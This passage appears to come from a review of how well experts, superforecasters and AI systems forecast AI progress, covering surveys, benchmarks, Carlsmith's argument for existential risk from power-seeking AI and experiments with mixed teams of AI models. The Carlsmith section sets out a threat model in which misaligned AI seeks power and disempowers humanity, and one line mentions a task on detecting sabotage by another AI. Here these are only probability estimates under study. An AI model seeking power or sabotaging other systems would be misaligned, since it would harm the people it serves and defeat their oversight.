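Mixing would have helped least on the Millennium Prize question, because every group had put the chance by the end of 2027 at around 10%. If the question resolves yes, each group would have a Brier score of about 0.81, and so would a pool of them. OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. The question might still resolve no if it requires an official prize, because the prize rules impose a wait of at least two years after publication. Several panelists gave low probabilities for that reason.

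The panelists' explanations contained information that was not reflected in the medians. Experts who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems, which later turned out to be Navier–Stokes. Experts who gave low probabilities mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate publicity. One mathematician wrote that AI could apply known techniques but seemed incapable of the creative work such problems require. This may have been a fair description of AI models at the time, but it was a poor prediction of what they could do a year later.

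Discussion might have helped the skeptics take DeepMind's progress seriously, but it might also have persuaded the optimists to defer to the mathematician, who had the most relevant expertise on the panel. The remark about DeepMind was also only indirect evidence of what was about to happen, because it was OpenAI that published the solution.

Todd's comparison is the best available across several questions, but it doesn't give each group's error on every question, so it can't show how often economists and computer scientists erred in different directions. The institute plans to score the expert subgroups as more questions resolve.

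### Superforecasters moved further

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first survey, about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. The scale runs from 5 to 10, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average expected level among people who answered both times:

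| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, and the gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. On other questions in the same survey, superforecasters predicted earlier dates than experts. Their median year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, was 2047, against 2050 for experts. Respondents also predicted when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

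Even 2028 may be too late an estimate. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete at a given success rate. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to what experts and superforecasters expected for the end of the year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the 50% horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon grew equally fast, it would have passed eight hours around October 2026.

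In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than experts did, so an organizer might have decided to give experts more weight on AI. For the eight-hour question, that would move the pooled forecast from 2028 toward 2030, which looks like the wrong direction. Weights based on past errors can go out of date quickly when one group is learning faster than the other.

### Whether convergence makes mixing pointless

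Averaging the forecasts of experts and superforecasters helps less as the two groups converge. On the question about AI's impact, an equal mix of the two in summer 2025 would have had a squared error 0.032 lower than the average of the groups' separate errors. This reduction is the square of half the gap between their forecasts, and half the gap was 0.18. By spring 2026, the reduction had shrunk to 0.007, and it would hardly matter in practice which group an organizer asked.

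Superforecasters may have changed their forecasts because they learned from the surprises of the previous year, in which case both groups may now be more accurate than any mixture of them was in 2025. But LEAP also publishes its results, and panelists can compare their forecasts with others'. Superforecasters may have moved partly because they saw the experts' forecasts, which would make the groups look more alike without either having learned anything new about AI. We can't distinguish these explanations from the change in the medians alone.

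Individuals can still disagree when groups converge. On the impact question, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. A pool still has plenty of disagreement to average out, but most of it is among members of the same group.

An organizer who wants forecasters with different errors may therefore do better to select people by their views on how AI will develop than by their profession. *Introducing LEAP* describes plans to identify "schools of thought" by grouping panelists who give similar answers across many questions. Teams chosen this way could differ far more in their forecasts than economists and computer scientists do, but a team chosen for its extreme views could easily have a higher average error.

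Todd's results suggest that the panel may have lacked the views of the heads of AI companies. He estimates that their predictions for the next six months tended to come true in six to eighteen months. Including their forecasts in LEAP's might have added some errors in the opposite direction from the panel's. In 2025, though, there were good reasons to hesitate, because these executives profit from high expectations and panelists pointed to failed predictions about self-driving cars and how soon AI would write most code. Among experts, the institute also had the most trouble recruiting staff of the top labs, who might have shared some of the executives' optimism without having to sell it to investors.

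## Dividing the work between experts, generalists and AI forecasters

In the surveys and tournaments so far, experts and superforecasters all gave numerical forecasts, and an expert's knowledge counted only if it changed their forecast. An organizer can instead have experts decide what is worth forecasting and generalists estimate how likely it is. The experts' probabilities then matter less, but the result depends on how well their questions capture what people want to know.

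### Experts write the questions and forecasters answer them

Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, proposed dividing national security work between scenario planners and forecasters. Scenario planners describe several very different futures, which helps a government imagine surprises but doesn't help it decide which future to prepare for. Forecasters give odds, but only on precise questions, and even the best do little better than chance on events three to five years away. Scoblic and Tetlock proposed that analysts write the scenarios and choose a cluster of short-run questions whose answers would show early which scenario is coming. Top forecasters would then estimate the probabilities.

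Scoblic and Tetlock's example starts from four scenarios for China in 2050, ranging from triumph to collapse. Early signs of a triumphant China might include control of Itu Aba, an island in the South China Sea that Taiwan holds, or economic growth above 10% in 2023. Each question has to be clear enough that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. They also want the questions in a cluster to be varied, so that one misleading sign doesn't count for too much.

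Accurate forecasters can't make up for a badly chosen question. If China is equally likely to take Taiwan in all four scenarios, even a perfect forecast of a takeover won't help analysts tell which scenario is coming. Analysts also find it hard to tell which events matter. Scoblic and Tetlock cite a study of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats were often bad at judging the historical importance of current events.

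Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried a simplified version in a pilot project called Foretell. CSET wrote three scenarios for 2025 about US-China relations and the AI industry (Page, Aiken and Murdick, *Future Indices*, 2020). It listed the trends that would lead to each scenario, found statistics that measured those trends, and asked a crowd to forecast the statistics.

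They then compared the crowd's forecasts with projections from past data. For example, the crowd expected trade between the US and China to reach $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the width of the projection's confidence interval, $156 billion, gives a "trend departure" of 0.9. This makes a gap count for less when the past data vary a lot. The average of this figure and three other signs of tension was 0.6. The table shows the departure for each trend and the direction that would favor each scenario.

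| Trend | Departure | Tense Economic-Security Balance | Virtually Integrated | Domestic & Securitized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China tensions | +0.6 | up | down | up |
| Pentagon investment in AI research | +0.2 | up | down | up |
| Commercial investment in AI research | +0.2 | up | up | down |
| Migration of skilled workers | −0.3 | not used | up | down |
| Remote technology work | +5.2 | not used | up | flat or down |

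Page and colleagues saw a close contest between the Tense and Domestic scenarios. They chose not to average the trends for each scenario, because with so few statistics this would have magnified any errors. Their concern was justified, since a single statistic, the number of remote jobs for software engineers, determines where Virtually Integrated ranks. A simple average puts that scenario first, at 0.86, with the statistic included and last, at −0.23, without it. The crowd's forecasts are the same in both calculations, so the ranking depends on which statistics the researchers chose.

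Foretell's crowd was also not clearly expert or generalist. Its roughly 1,000 registered forecasters were mostly graduate students in relevant fields, and nobody had selected them for accuracy. CSET planned to compare them with subject experts, but in an early check of 16 resolved questions it compared them with historical projections instead. After that check, CSET thought the crowd might be good at spotting when a trend would break.

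A second trial brought the crowd's forecasts into a debate among experts and policymakers about the Pentagon's relationship with Silicon Valley. CSET was trying to help policymakers, who often care about questions too big to forecast directly and can't see from a probability alone why it matters. According to CSET, Foretell became part of INFER, a larger program that supports US government decisions, in January 2022.

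### A review of the argument that AI will seek power

Another arrangement is for a specialist to build the whole argument and generalists to estimate each step. A report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divides the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI into six steps, and in 2023 Good Judgment Inc. asked superforecasters to review it. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares the superforecasters' probabilities with Carlsmith's own. The table adds medians for twelve earlier reviewers, mostly philosophers and people who work on AI risk. Each median excludes reviewers who didn't answer that step.

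| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Earlier reviewers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI that plans and understands its strategic position | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look useful | 40% | 57.5% | 58% |
| Misaligned systems seek power and do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 25% |
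| They permanently disempower nearly all humans | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 40% |
| All six steps | 5% | about 3% | 1% |

Good Judgment's review mixed generalist superforecasters with superforecasters who were also AI experts. The company labeled ten of the individual reviewers as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. The reviewers first forecast and wrote their reviews alone. Then they worked as a team on a platform where they could challenge each other. Other superforecasters joined them there, and everyone could update their forecasts in May 2023. The final medians combine everyone's forecasts, so they don't show whether the AI experts changed the generalists' minds.

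Forecasters could reach similar totals for quite different reasons. One non-expert gave an overall chance of 0.1%, mainly because they saw only a 1% chance that large failures would lead to human disempowerment. Another put that chance at 10% but still gave an overall chance of 0.3%, partly because they doubted that such AI would be feasible by 2070.

Superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith and the earlier reviewers mainly about the second half of the argument. Their probabilities for the first three steps multiply to 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%, but their probabilities for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. So they mostly accepted that people would build powerful AI and have trouble aligning it, but doubted that it would overpower humanity.

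The forecast is hard to divide between the superforecasters and Carlsmith. With the superforecasters' numbers for the first three steps and Carlsmith's for the last three, the chance of catastrophe is about 10%. With the two swapped, it is 0.1%. The second half of the argument is less technical than the first, but it isn't clearly a job for generalists. Whether people could contain a hostile AI depends partly on what the AI can do, and Carlsmith regards the last step as largely a matter of ethics, where he sees less reason to defer to forecasters.

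The superforecasters' answers also depended on how the question was asked. Their medians for the six steps multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. The median of people's totals needn't match the product of the medians, and people may also forget to assume that all the earlier steps are true when they estimate a later one. In a separate question, the superforecasters put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 at 40%, half their figure for the kind of AI in Carlsmith's first step. Carlsmith wonders whether the two definitions differ enough to explain the gap.

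He moved his estimate only slightly toward the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their forecasts on long-run questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already expected many thoughtful people to give lower estimates than his. But he recognizes that good forecasters may be better at weighing familiar arguments than at finding new ones, and that a written review may not show how well they weigh them.

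Carlsmith's response is reasonable, but a specialist who accepts the generalists' probabilities only when their arguments are convincing is still making the forecast alone. Case reports like this one and Foretell's also rarely have a control group. To find out what the division of labor added, Good Judgment would have needed to compare its teams with similar ones without AI experts, on questions that resolve well before 2070.

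### When AI takes the generalist's job

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. If AI can do the same job, an engineer or economist could use it as a skilled generalist on every question. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench to track how AI systems compare with superforecasters. Good Judgment reports that in a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's superforecaster score by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030.

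By July 2026, several AI systems were probably as accurate as superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Its accuracy did not differ clearly from that of the superforecasters (p = 0.41). For the first time, an AI system also ranked above superforecasters on "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute considers these a better test of judgment than the questions it generates from economic and other data.

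The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. It cautions that this method becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round for the fall of 2026.

The benchmark also poses a problem for mixed teams because it shows forecasters a market price from ten days before the deadline. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous critic, analyzed 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price from the day the forecasts were due. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for multiple testing. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the market on an uncorrected test.

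Dominus also compared the benchmark's own AI models with and without access to the market price. On a scale where 100 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. A market price is a pooled forecast, largely from people, so these models were in effect working with a human crowd and making its forecast worse. The leading system did improve on the price, scoring 5.7 points more than copying it would have, but so did the superforecasters, who had also seen market prices and scored 4.7 points more.

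The name "market question" can also be misleading. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the institute's examples include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which is mostly a question about climate data. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to look for flaws, but this one is easy to check. An organization that asks an unusual question about AI policy may have no market price and little data to give the AI.

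Metaculus runs a separate contest with fresh human forecasts. In the summer 2026 season, a team of ten professionals finished 0.26 points a question ahead of a team of the ten best bots (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The difference is far from significant (p = 0.935) and implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so either side could have a modest advantage. But the professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, and a lead that large would have been obvious in the 2026 results.

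Human professionals still took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring season. Selecting the bots also mattered a great deal. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and averaging a few good bots worked better, as it does with human crowds.

### Questions these contests leave out

These results come from questions that resolve fairly soon. For example, Metaculus reports that the 297 questions bots forecast in the spring season all resolved by May. Neither contest shows whether AI can replace superforecasters on questions about 2050.

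Dividing the work depends on conditional questions, which are another weak point for AI forecasters. Every step after the first in Carlsmith's argument is conditional, and so is a forecast of unemployment that assumes rapid AI progress. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The specialists he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions in November 2026, and were preparing a new benchmark.

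Causal questions are even harder. Suppose unemployment is more likely to rise if a government regulates AI. The regulation may destroy jobs, or the government may regulate because jobs are already disappearing. A conditional forecast doesn't distinguish the two. AI could help by forecasting outcomes under many combinations of circumstances, which would take people far too long, but its answers are difficult to check because history can't be rerun. The institute's researchers are therefore testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game that they can replay from a saved position with one thing changed.

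AI progress may be the worst subject on which to replace human forecasters with AI. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI's system solved one not long afterward. AI models are trained largely on human writing and often have access to human forecasts, so they may well share human biases about AI.

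### People forecasting with AI help

AI could also help people make their own forecasts. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult one of three chatbots. One chatbot followed superforecasters' methods, and the researchers told another to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts. People with either of the first two chatbots were roughly a quarter more accurate than the control group.

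Surprisingly, the badly instructed assistant helped about as much as the other one. People may have ignored its worst advice, or both assistants may have helped mainly by supplying relevant facts. The trial also used only six questions, so one unusual question can change the results a lot. The participants were not chosen as domain experts or superforecasters, so the trial provides little evidence about what an AI researcher would gain from such help.

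The study also compared people who had more help with people who had less. Now that the best AI systems forecast about as well as superforecasters, a person with an AI assistant also has to beat the assistant working alone. Otherwise the person may be adding nothing, or making the forecast worse by overruling good advice. Good Judgment recommends combining superforecasters with AI. That may be right, but the company bases its argument on skills that benchmarks don't measure, such as teamwork and writing good questions, and not on a trial.

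A fair test needs forecasts from each group on the same questions. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) has some of this data, with forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems. However, the experts forecast only six of the events, and the forecasts were not all made on the same dates.

### Teams of different AI models

Researchers can copy an AI model exactly, so they can compare a mixed team with one whose members are identical. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) formed groups of three from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5. Some groups had one copy of each model and others had three copies of the same one. The models answered 202 Metaculus questions, then saw their group's forecasts and reasoning and answered again. The table gives the log loss of each group's median forecast. Log loss,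 like the Brier score, is lower for better forecasts, but it penalizes confident mistakes more.

| Group | Before exchange | After exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Copies, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Copies, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Seeing each other's reasoning improved the mixed groups' forecasts by about 4%, though only the change in the first row is statistically significant. The copies did slightly worse afterwards. When everyone had the same information, the mixed groups' change and the copies' change differed by 0.040, about two and a half times the standard error of that difference if the results are independent. When they had different information, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

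The mixed groups were also more accurate than the groups of copies before any exchange, by 0.024 and 0.042, so combining separate answers from different models helped at least as much as the exchange did. But the scores for copies are averaged over all three models, so these figures don't show that a mixed group would beat three copies of the best model.

Schneider and Schramm hoped to learn whether models benefit from pooling facts that only one model has. They couldn't, because the extra facts didn't make the models' forecasts significantly more accurate in the first place.

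Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, let three small models from different companies exchange short messages until they agreed. On 31 of 44 questions about the 2026 soccer World Cup, the groups' agreed forecasts were more accurate than an average of the models' separate ones. Overall, the agreed forecasts were about as accurate as a real-money prediction market, even though the models had no access to news. However, the market's favorite won 35 times, so discussion could have helped just by making the models more confident in favorites.

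The researchers also tested groups made up of copies of the same model, though not on the World Cup. Discussion did not improve these groups' estimates of the number of disks in a jar or their reviews of scientific papers, while groups of different models improved on both tasks. This agrees with the forecasting experiment by Schneider and Schramm and suggests that discussion helps when members can contribute different things.

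Even so, the mixed groups did not beat a member that was systematically better. Google's model alone was more accurate than the groups on the World Cup and the jars, and Anthropic's was more accurate on the papers. This fits the condition for useful mixing, which isn't met when one member is much better and the others' errors are too similar to its own.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues still favor mixed groups, because the best model changed from task to task and couldn't have been identified beforehand. Google's model was the weakest at reviewing papers and at a fourth task, detecting sabotage by another AI. This is a good reason to use a mixed group when there is no relevant track record. But someone choosing a forecaster would look at past forecasts rather than skill at counting disks. One World Cup is also too little evidence to tell whether the model that did best would lead on the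 next set of questions.
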